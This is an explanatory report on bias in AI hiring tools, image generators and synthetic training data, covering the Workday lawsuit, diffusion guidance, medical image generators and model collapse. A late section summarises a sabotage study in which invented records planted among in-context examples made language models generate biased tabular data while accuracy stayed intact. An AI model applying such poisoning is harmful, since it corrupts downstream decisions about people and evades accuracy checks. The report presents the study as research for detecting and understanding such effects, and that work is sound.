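In June 2026 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). The claims include disability discrimination and violations of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). Workday had argued that the state's civil rights laws did not apply. The judge called this argument "odd", since it would seem to expose the company to the laws of every other state and country instead (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*).

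The June ruling lets the case continue without deciding whether the software discriminated. The tools at issue may not be language models, so the audits of GPT, Claude and other models are not evidence for either side. Better evidence would come from Workday's records of how its tools scored real applicants, which could show whether equally qualified people from different groups received different results.

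## Whether image generators exaggerate the patterns they learned

When a user asks an image generator for "a photo of an engineer", the picture will show a man or a woman although the request mentions neither. The generator learned what engineers look like from captioned pictures, mostly collected from the web. Audits often find that its pictures show too many men, but "too many" can mean three things.

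Suppose men make up 55% of the workers in an occupation but appear in 70% of its training pictures and 90% of its generated pictures.

| Compared with | Share of men | Excess in generated pictures | What the excess measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | 70% | 20 points | Bias amplification |
| Real workforce | 55% | 35 points | Misrepresentation of who does the job |
| Equal shares | 50% | 40 points | Departure from equal representation |

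Only the comparison with the training pictures measures bias amplification. The share of men in the generated pictures was 35 points higher than in the workforce; 15 of those points were already in the training pictures, and the generator added the other 20. A generator that showed 60% men would have weakened the pattern it learned, but its pictures would still have a higher share of men than the workforce. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, note that comparisons with real-world statistics cannot distinguish a model that amplified the bias in its data from one that copied it.

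### Why the likeliest answer exaggerates

Suppose 70% of the people in an occupation are men, both in the training data and in reality. A program has to guess whether each of 100 of these people is a man or a woman, with no other information about them. If it always gives the most likely answer, it answers "man" 100 times and is right 70 times. If it guesses at random in the training proportions, it answers "man" about 70 times but is right only about 58 times (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). Guessing at random preserves the 70% share, but a developer who judges programs by their accuracy will prefer the one that always answers "man".

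Better evidence reduces the exaggeration. If photographs clearly show whether 80 of the 100 people are men or women, and the program labels the other 20 as men, it labels 76 people as men in total.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, found this exaggeration in models that label photographs. One model chose the most probable combination of activity, people and objects for each picture. Men were 33% of the people cooking in its training pictures, but only 16% of those it labelled as cooking in new pictures. Across 212 activities, the link with gender strengthened by an average of 5 percentage points, and by 7 points for activities in which one sex made up more than 70% of the training examples. The researchers adjusted the labels for all the test pictures together to keep each activity's ratio of men to women close to the training ratio. This removed about 40% of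 the exaggeration with almost no loss of accuracy.

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) ran controlled experiments with image classifiers in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, creating two artificial groups by inverting some of the images. The classifiers exaggerated partial links between group and class, mostly when the group was easier to recognise than the class. This suggests that a model relies on group membership when the rest of the image does not clearly show the class.

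### How generators choose a picture

Stable Diffusion and many other image generators are diffusion models. They start with random noise and remove it in steps until a picture remains. Different noise produces different pictures, so a diffusion model samples from many possibilities and could in principle reproduce the 70% pattern.

Developers usually change this with a setting called guidance, which makes pictures match the prompt more closely. At each step, the model computes one direction of change with the prompt and another without it, then exaggerates the difference:

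guided direction = direction with prompt + w × (direction with prompt − direction without prompt)

When w is zero, the model follows the prompt's ordinary direction. In an idealised calculation where men and women are equally common across the training data, guidance raises the odds that an image shows a man from 0.7/0.3 to (0.7/0.3)^(1+w), so the share of men rises from 70% to 84% when w is 1 and to 93% when w is 2. Real generators follow this formula only loosely.

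Roos and colleagues tested whether image generators exaggerate bias, using models trained on coloured digits and on faces in which most young people were women and most old people were men. The same trained model produced pictures with less bias than the training data at low guidance and more at high guidance. The number of steps also mattered. With Stable Diffusion 2.1, the share of lawyers who were men varied from 94.9% to 98.7%, and it kept rising with more steps after picture quality had levelled off.

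A model's design can matter too. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) reports that a basic model trained on face photographs, 58% of which showed women, almost reproduced that share, while deeper models exaggerated it.

### Matching the prompts to the captions

The most thorough comparison of a public generator with its own training data is *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* by Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023). They studied Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, whose training pictures and captions are public. For each of 62 occupations, they generated 500 pictures from each of four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They compared these with training pictures whose captions named the occupation, using this measure:

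amplification = |% women in generated pictures − 50| − |% women in training pictures − 50|

Women appeared in 25% of the training pictures of engineers and 10% of the generated ones. These shares are 25 and 40 points below an even split, so amplification was 15 points. The researchers then changed which captions they compared with the prompts. The results are for version 1.4, averaged over occupations.

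| Comparison | Amplification |
|---|---|
| Short prompts and all captions naming the occupation | 12.6 points |
| Short prompts and captions that do not mention gender | 8.7 points |
| Short prompts and the captions most similar to them | 6.8 points |
| Short prompts and similar captions that do not mention gender | 4.4 points |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.7 points |

People who write captions tend to mention gender when it is unusual for the job. In the training data, 68% of the captions for female mechanics mentioned gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. Suppose the same rates apply to the occupation in the first example, which has 700 men and 300 women in its training pictures. The captions that do not mention gender would then describe 490 men and 96 women, so 84% are men. A generator that copied this pattern perfectly would show 84% men for prompts that did not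 mention gender. Only 6 of the 20 points of apparent amplification would remain.

For engineers, this explained the whole difference. Women appeared in 40% of the training pictures whose captions mentioned gender, but in only 10% of the other training pictures and 10% of the generated ones.

The same word can also mean different things in training captions and short prompts. Training captions with the word "president" described the heads of companies and associations, while the generator produced images of heads of state, often American ones, for the prompt "a photo of the face of a president".

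The 0.7-point result makes the model look more faithful than it is, because many of the captions specified gender and the generator followed them 98% of the time. Amplification was 2.1 points for captions that didn't specify gender. Detailed captions also leave less doubt about who should appear, which may be why guidance had little to exaggerate. Almost 9 points of amplification remained with the prompt "A portrait photo of", followed by the occupation, even after the researchers restricted the captions in both ways. They also excluded occupations for which the training and generated pictures leaned in opposite directions.

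Most of the apparent amplification in this old model therefore came from comparing prompts with differently worded training captions. Users still get lopsided pictures, because they write short prompts and rarely imitate those captions. Someone who asks for an engineer gets a woman only one time in ten. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to resemble the prompts people use. Their results also imply that adding pictures captioned "female engineer" might do little to change what someone gets when they ask for "an engineer".

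### Pictures compared with the workforce

Most studies of occupations compare generated pictures with labour statistics, because companies rarely publish their training data. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, asked 13 commercial generators for one picture of each of 75 professions and grouped the professions by stereotype.

| Professions | Men in the US workforce | Men in generated pictures |
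|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 81.1% | 93.0% |
| Not stereotyped | 49.8% | 68.3% |
| Stereotypically female | 17.0% | 22.5% |

Pictures of stereotypically male jobs were about 12 percentage points more male than the workforce. Pictures of stereotypically female jobs did not differ significantly from the workforce. Contreras says the generators showed fewer men in these jobs than the labour data, but by his own percentages they showed slightly more. The largest excess of men was in jobs without a stereotype, so the generators seem to overrepresent men in general as well as exaggerate stereotypes.

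The models varied widely. In jobs without a stereotype, 96% of Recraft V3's pictures and 88% of GPT Image 1's showed men, compared with 44% for both Imagen 4 and Amazon's Nova Canvas. Nova Canvas was closest to equal shares overall, but it showed men in 64% of its pictures of stereotypically male jobs, which is too few by the workforce standard. With only 25 pictures per model in each category, these figures could be off by almost 20 percentage points. Contreras works for Aymara, whose software wrote the prompts and scored the pictures. He used language models to find the labour statistics.

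A larger study found a much stronger bias towards men in older models. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 pictures of 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion, released between 2022 and 2024. Men appeared in 76% of all the pictures and in 58% of those of historically female jobs. Across all the occupations, the models underrepresented women by 20 to 31 percentage points. The study's summary gives an average of 20 to 46 points, but the 46 is only for historically female jobs in one version, SDXL. Women hold 48% of the scientific jobs in the US data but appeared in 1% to 18% of the pictures of scientists.

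SDXL did worse than the two versions before it, and its successor, SD 3 Medium, did better than all three. But the researchers generated every picture at 512 by 512 pixels, a smaller size than SDXL was designed for. They also used an automatic classifier to identify men, and checked it by hand on only 50 pictures. It classified 40% of SDXL's nurses as men. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), a study of hospital jobs, SDXL and five other open models produced only female nurses. The two studies used different prompts, but such a large disagreement about the same model is a reason to treat the exact gaps with caution.

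Gupta and Brown also ran an exploratory check on a newer commercial system, GPT-image-1, with 20 pictures of each of five occupations. About 70% showed men, compared with about 84% for the older models. The check used a single prompt and larger pictures, so it is only weak evidence of progress.

Smaller studies also find that the result depends on the model and the wording:

- In *Beyond the Prompt*, five of the six models showed surgeons as men 92% to 100% of the time, while the sixth, FLUX, showed mostly women.
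- *The Digital Mirror* (2025) compared pictures with Finnish labour statistics. Ideogram's pictures roughly matched them, but DALL-E 3 showed women in only 47% of its pictures of jobs where women are over 90% of the workforce.
- In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), Midjourney showed men in 82% of its pictures when the prompt named an occupation, and in 66% when it described the role instead.

### Recent tests of commercial generators

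In *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*, Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026) tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT Image 2, and Imagen 4 with 25 prompts based on university lectures. Each model produced 250 pictures. The table counts the people in them, some of whom the researchers could not classify as men or women.

| Model | Men in pictures of one person | Men in pictures of groups |
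|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 125 of 134 (93%) | 240 of 460 (52%) |
| Imagen 4 | 87 of 114 (76%) | 507 of 788 (64%) |

Men are about 74% of computer science undergraduates in the United States. GPT Image 2 showed a higher share of men than that when it drew one person and a lower share when it drew a group. This fits the explanation that image generators favor the most likely answer, since a picture of one programmer has room only for the most typical one, while a group can include several kinds of people. All ten of GPT Image 2's pictures of one person using AI showed men, while all ten of Imagen 4's showed women. The researchers did not test whether favoring the most likely answer caused the difference between single and group pictures, and later training that encourages diverse groups could produce the same result.

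Generators can also have opposite defaults when the prompt names no job. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) generated 3,200 pictures from phrases such as "a person". GPT Image 1.5 showed men 71% of the time, and Gemini Flash 2.5 Image showed women 94% of the time. The wording also mattered. GPT Image 1.5 showed men 99% of the time for "a human being" but 28% of the time for "someone", so an audit of that model using only one of these phrases could have reported a strong bias in either direction.

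None of these commercial results measures bias amplification, because the training data are private. Even for a developer with access to the data, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) write in *Position*, matching the share of women in the data to the share wanted in the output is not enough, and no current training method reliably produces a chosen share. DALL-E 2 had shown mostly white men as chief executives, so OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more varied, but the model's learned association remained and could still affect pictures made from prompts that OpenAI did not alter.

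## Training new models on generated data

Developers use generative models to make training examples, called synthetic data, for other models. Some train on synthetic data deliberately, for instance to give a classifier more X-rays of a group that appears in few real images. Others do so unintentionally because they collect training data from the web, where machine-generated text and images are increasingly common.

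### Filling a gap with generated patients

Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2023), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, describe a method for medical images with three steps:

1. Train a diffusion model on real images, so that it can draw a given diagnosis and, if wanted, a given sex, age group or other attribute.
2. Generate new images, with every group equally common but the original mix of diagnoses.
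3. Train a classifier on the real and generated images together.

In one test, Ktena and colleagues used 201,055 chest X-rays for training and X-rays from a different source for testing. Adding generated images raised the average AUC by 5.2% and narrowed the gap between men and women by 44.6%. In another test, they kept at most 100 skin images of one sex in the classifier's training data. Adding generated images raised the share of high-risk skin conditions that the classifier detected in an Australian dataset by 63.5% and shrank the gap between the sexes by a factor of 7.5. The large gains in the skin test depended on this artificial shortage. With up to 1,000 images of the scarcer sex, they report a minor decline in performance on patients like those in the training data.

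A relative reduction in a gap means little without the starting figure, because a gap that shrinks by a factor of 7.5 could have started at 15 points or at 1.5. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues, 2025) reports both the relative reduction and the starting figure. Its image generator, RoentGen-v2, is a version of Stable Diffusion trained further on about 68,000 chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. Each prompt states a patient's age, race and sex, followed by the radiologist's conclusions. For every report, the researchers requested images for all combinations of two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups, so that the requests did not link any disease to a particular group. They ended up with 565,154 images.

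The best way to use these images was to train a classifier on them first and then on about 66,000 real ones. The table compares this method with training on the real images alone. The underdiagnosis rate is the share of ill patients whom the classifier labels as having no finding. Each gap is the difference between the best-served and worst-served of eight groups defined by sex and age.

| Test X-rays | AUC | Gap in AUC | Gap in underdiagnosis rate |
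|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC (same hospital) | 0.772 → 0.798 | 0.110 → 0.104 | 61 → 52 points |
| CheXpert | 0.700 → 0.732 | 0.114 → 0.085 | 43 → 35 points |
| NIH | 0.661 → 0.726 | 0.210 → 0.168 | 35 → 27 points |
| PadChest | 0.721 → 0.781 | 0.295 → 0.315 | 60 → 49 points |

The paper's summary gives these results as a 6.5% increase in accuracy, which is a relative gain in AUC, and a 19.3% reduction in the underdiagnosis gap. Despite the improvement, a gap of 49 points is still very large, and the AUC gap on PadChest widened slightly. Between groups defined by sex and race, the underdiagnosis gap on MIMIC fell from 26 to 21 points, while the AUC gap stayed at 0.149.

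It is unclear how much the balancing helped. The researchers compared four training strategies, but none used an equally large set of generated images that kept the hospital's original mix of patients. Some or all of the benefit could therefore have come from simply having more images.

*FairGen* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares its own image generator, also called FairGen, with ordinary Stable Diffusion. FairGen is trained more often on rare combinations of disease and group, and also on physicians' judgments of which of two images is more medically accurate. The table shows gaps between groups defined by skin tone, sex or age.

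| Training images | Selection rates, skin | Equal opportunity, skin | Equal opportunity, chest X-rays | Equal opportunity, brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 18.22 | 7.56 | 0.61 | 1.68 |
| Real and Stable Diffusion | 25.04 | 8.19 | 0.43 | 1.87 |
| Real and FairGen | 4.51 | 2.70 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

Ordinary generated images widened both skin gaps, while FairGen's images made them much smaller. Part of FairGen's advantage may come from the classifier's training, which also gave some groups more weight. Li and colleagues describe overall accuracy as competitive with training on real images. On chest X-rays, the AUC for men was 0.74 with FairGen and 0.71 with Stable Diffusion.

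The paper's main result for skin images is a 95.9% improvement in fairness. This figure matches the average of four relative changes, including a 203% increase in one score. The two gaps for skin images in the table shrank by 75% and 64%. For brain scans, the gap in selection rates exceeds the equal opportunity gap by exactly 1.00 for six of the seven methods tested, a pattern that two separate measurements would be unlikely to produce.

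### Generators that have seen few cases

A generator can have the same shortage of data as the classifier it is supposed to help. RoentGen-v2, an X-ray generator, learned from 45,102 X-rays of White patients and 2,452 of Asian patients. Other classifiers checked whether each generated image matched the requested sex, race and age, and the system dropped a prompt after repeated failures. Of the roughly 156,000 prompts for each racial group, nearly all succeeded for White, Black and Hispanic patients, but about 37% failed for Asian patients. The check covers only sex, race and age, so an image can pass as an X-ray of an Asian woman and still show her pneumonia badly.

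Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*, warn that poor generated images of a group can distort what a classifier learns about the patients it was meant to serve better. In their version of the Boston data, the rarest combinations of age, sex and race had only 47 to 92 images each, from 26 to 48 patients. Their generator, CompDiff, learns age, sex and race separately, so it can combine what it learned from older patients, from women and from Asian patients to generate images for older Asian women.

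To test this, they removed 16 such combinations from the training data and asked two radiologists to rate generated X-rays of the missing groups. On a scale from 1 to 5 for realism, real images scored 4.92, CompDiff's images scored 4.17, and images from a retrained RoentGen-v2 scored 2.36. FairDiffusion, a method that adjusts the weight of each group during training, scored 4.13, so CompDiff's advantage over it was negligible. CompDiff's images matched the requested medical findings better than those of either competitor.

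The effect on classifiers was smaller than one might expect from these ratings. On the Boston test set, classifiers trained only on generated images had an average AUC of 0.796 with CompDiff's images and 0.785 with RoentGen-v2's. In most comparisons, the group that RoentGen-v2's classifiers served worst also did better with CompDiff. These results support the claim that image quality matters, but they do not show that RoentGen-v2's images harmed anyone compared with using no generated images.

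Generated patients might also help measure a classifier's accuracy on a small group. For the nine rarest combinations, the test set had only 6 to 47 real images each. AUC estimates from these images differed by 0.074 on average from those based on a larger, separate set of real images, while estimates from CompDiff's images differed by 0.023. For the nine most common combinations, the real images gave the smaller error, 0.010 compared with 0.038. Ibrahim and colleagues tested only one classifier this way.

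### Where the added information comes from

Generating more cases does not by itself add information about a group. Suppose 20 of the lender's 50 self-employed borrowers in group B defaulted, a rate of 40%, although the true rate is 30%. A generator that learns only from these 50 borrowers could produce 5,000 more with a default rate of about 40%. An analyst who treated the generated borrowers as real people would calculate a standard error of 0.7 percentage points instead of about 7, and would wrongly conclude that the true rate is close to 40%.

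The successful generators had other sources of information:

- Ktena and colleagues used unlabelled images for some tasks. Their generator for slides of lymph-node tissue learned from 1.8 million images without diagnoses as well as 455,954 with them. Their skin-image generator also saw unlabelled images from the places where they later tested the classifier.
- RoentGen-v2 learned from the same hospital's X-rays as the classifier, but it started from a model trained on a vast number of ordinary pictures, and it read radiologists' conclusions instead of a short list of disease labels.
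- FairGen used physicians' judgements about which images showed a disease correctly.

All three also draw on data from other groups. A generator whose training images show pneumonia mostly in White patients can use those images to learn how to depict pneumonia in an Asian patient. This is sound if the disease looks alike in both groups, but it can fail for skin diseases. Li and colleagues point out that psoriasis is often salmon pink on light skin but greyish or violet on dark skin. A generator trained on few images of psoriasis on dark skin may just darken the skin around a pink patch.

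Balanced images can help even if they add no new information, because they break a link between group and disease that the classifier would otherwise use as a shortcut. This would explain some of the gain from RoentGen-v2. But if the diseases really are more common in one group, the classifier also needs real data to learn how common they are.

### Models trained on their own output

When a model learns from another model's output, rare cases can disappear by chance. Suppose one of 1,000 training records describes a rare kind of person. A generator learns every frequency perfectly and produces 1,000 new records, which become the training data for the next generator. There is a 37% chance that none of the new records describes that kind of person, and after five rounds the chance rises to about 73%. In some runs the rare kind becomes more common instead, so its average share across runs does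 not change. But once it has disappeared from a run, it cannot return unless someone adds real data.

Researchers call the gradual loss of rare cases and quality through repeated training on generated data "model collapse". The loss is faster and more systematic when generators produce likely outputs disproportionately often. If each round reduces a group's share of the data by a fifth, five rounds take it from 10% to 3.3%.

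In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested whether the gap between men and women also grows. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 real biographies of people in 28 occupations. Then, for five rounds, they had the model write new biographies and trained it on them. In one version of the experiment, the model completed real biographies from their openings, and in the other it wrote whole biographies after being shown three real examples.

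After each round, the model chose between two possible occupations, such as nurse and physician, for each person in a set of real biographies it had not trained on. The table shows the typical gap, in percentage points, between how often it chose correctly for men and for women. Overall accuracy is in brackets.

| Further rounds | Real biographies again | Completed biographies | Whole biographies generated |
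|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 (80%) | 13.2 (80%) | 13.2 (80%) |
| 1 | 12.6 (81%) | 15.8 (81%) | 16.4 (79%) |
| 2 | 11.3 (80%) | 15.4 (80%) | 18.8 (79%) |
| 3 | 12.4 (79%) | 15.9 (80%) | 15.6 (78%) |
| 4 | 12.6 (74%) | 20.4 (82%) | 13.9 (77%) |
| 5 | Not tested | 19.4 (77%) | 13.5 (72%) |

With completed biographies, the gap reached 20.4 points in the fourth round. With whole biographies, it peaked at 18.8 points in the second round and then shrank, but only as the model got worse at the task. By the fifth round, the model's score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge had fallen from 42% to 25%, about what guessing would achieve.

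The results for real biographies are the best evidence that generated text caused the gap to grow. After four further rounds on real text, the model had lost nearly as much general knowledge as the one trained on completed biographies, but its gap had not grown. Some stereotypes became much stronger with completed biographies. For example, the model recognised female nurses 9 points more often than male nurses at the start and 43 points more often after five rounds.

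Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness deteriorates before general ability does. In the first round, the gap did rise while the general-knowledge score hardly changed. But the largest increase in the gap, in the fourth round, came after that score had already dropped by almost 7 points. Results for single occupations also vary widely between rounds. The gap for physicians was 44 points in the fourth round and 12 in the fifth, so some of the movement in the averages may be due to chance.

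Repeated training may not be the main problem either. In another version, every round restarted from the same earlier model. The gap rose to 16 or 18 points after the first round and mostly stayed between 16 and 20, which suggests that training once on generated text caused much of the increase.

The model is tiny by current standards, and larger ones may behave differently. The experiment added no new human-written text after the start, whereas the web continues to gain some. Some human text did remain, because the original opening made up nearly half of an average completed biography. Proskurina and colleagues cite earlier work in which keeping enough human data prevented or slowed model collapse.

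### Generated pictures in later training sets

A 2024 paper by Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, which *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) cites, states a general claim in its title: *Fairness feedback loops: Training on synthetic data amplifies bias*. The results for images are less uniform. In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* (2024), Chen, Hirota and colleagues took about 2.8 million captioned pictures from the web and replaced 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of them with pictures that Stable Diffusion generated from the same captions. They then trained a model to match pictures with text.

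As the share of generated pictures in the training data grew, the model's accuracy gap between age groups widened, the gap between men and women narrowed, and the gap between skin tones stayed the same. About half of the results had no clear trend. In a separate test of two captioning models, one model's captions revealed more about the skin tone of the people shown after training on generated pictures, but the other model's did not.

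Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons. In a labelled sample of the original pictures, lighter-skinned people already outnumbered darker-skinned people by about ten to one, so the generator had little room to make the imbalance worse. The generator also often blurred faces, which may have stopped the later model from learning about gender and age. This second effect would disappear with a better generator.

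The captions may be another reason, since Chen and colleagues used ones that people had written for real pictures, and Stable Diffusion hardly amplified gender bias when Seshadri and colleagues gave it similar prompts. Users' shorter prompts might have given a different result. The experiment also covered only one generation, so it cannot rule out a gradual loss over several generations.

### Tables generated from a few examples

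Someone with 80 real records like the lender's can also put them in a prompt and ask a language model for thousands more. Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, tested four models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. As they increased the share of Black people in the examples, the share in the generated records rose roughly in proportion. When they made high incomes more common among the women in the examples, high incomes also became more common among the generated women, but not among the generated men. With more examples, the models copied these patterns more closely, which helps if the examples are representative and does harm if they are skewed.

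The researchers also simulated sabotage by including, among the 80 examples from the COMPAS data, invented African American defendants with unremarkable records who reoffended. Each language model generated 5,000 rows, and the researchers trained a random forest on them and tested it on real defendants. The table shows the gap in predicted outcomes between African American and other defendants.

| Model that generated the rows | No invented examples | 30% invented | 60% invented |
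|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-8B | 12 points | 32 points | 29 points |
| Mistral-7B | 5 points | 27 points | 35 points |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 23 points | 27 points | 43 points |
| Qwen-70B | 34 points | 43 points | 57 points |

A random forest trained on the real data had a gap of 13 points. The invented examples hardly affected accuracy, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not notice them. In a test on COMPAS, a standard filter for unusual records removed all of the invented examples but also 47% of the genuine ones.

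Sabotage is an extreme case, but the results in the first column, which involved none, should still worry an ordinary user. Given 80 genuine examples, Qwen-70B generated rows with a gap more than twice as large as the one in the real data. No one deliberately put that extra disparity in the prompt, so some of it may have come from the model's general training.

The same general training also makes the method useful. On the Adult income data, classifiers trained on rows from the language models scored between 0.64 and 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Classifiers trained on rows from four conventional generators that had learned from the same 80 examples scored between 0.45 and 0.57, and training on the full real data gave 0.85.

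The gap between groups can shrink even when the data hasn't improved. In a diabetes dataset, the invented examples were young people with the disease, who are less common in reality. Adding them narrowed the gap between age groups for all four models, because the false cases offset a difference already in the data.

### When generated data repair a dataset

The experiments point to three conditions under which generated data are more likely to help than to harm.

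Developers need to keep real data in the training set. A classifier trained only on RoentGen-v2's 565,154 generated images had an AUC of 0.756 on X-rays from its own hospital, below the 0.772 it reached with about 66,000 real ones. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a standard score for caption quality fell from 105 to 102 when generated pictures replaced 80% of the real ones, and to 85 when they replaced all of them. Keeping some real text is not always enough. With the biographies, the gap grew even though every completed biography began with real words.

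The labels also have to be correct. If the lender's files include the 70 false defaults, a generator trained on them will produce group B borrowers who default 37% of the time instead of 30%. Generating equal numbers from each group would multiply the false defaults. RoentGen-v2 has a similar problem, because its classifiers learned from disease labels that software had extracted, sometimes incorrectly, from radiologists' reports.

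Finally, the generator has to represent the group well, including how the outcome of interest appears in that group. Neither realistic images nor a smaller gap between groups is enough to show this. The best test is whether the final classifier becomes more accurate for real people in the group, measured on data that neither the generator nor the classifier was trained on. A hospital with only 26 patients from a group can generate thousands of synthetic ones for training, but it still needs more real patients from that group to test whether the classifier improved.
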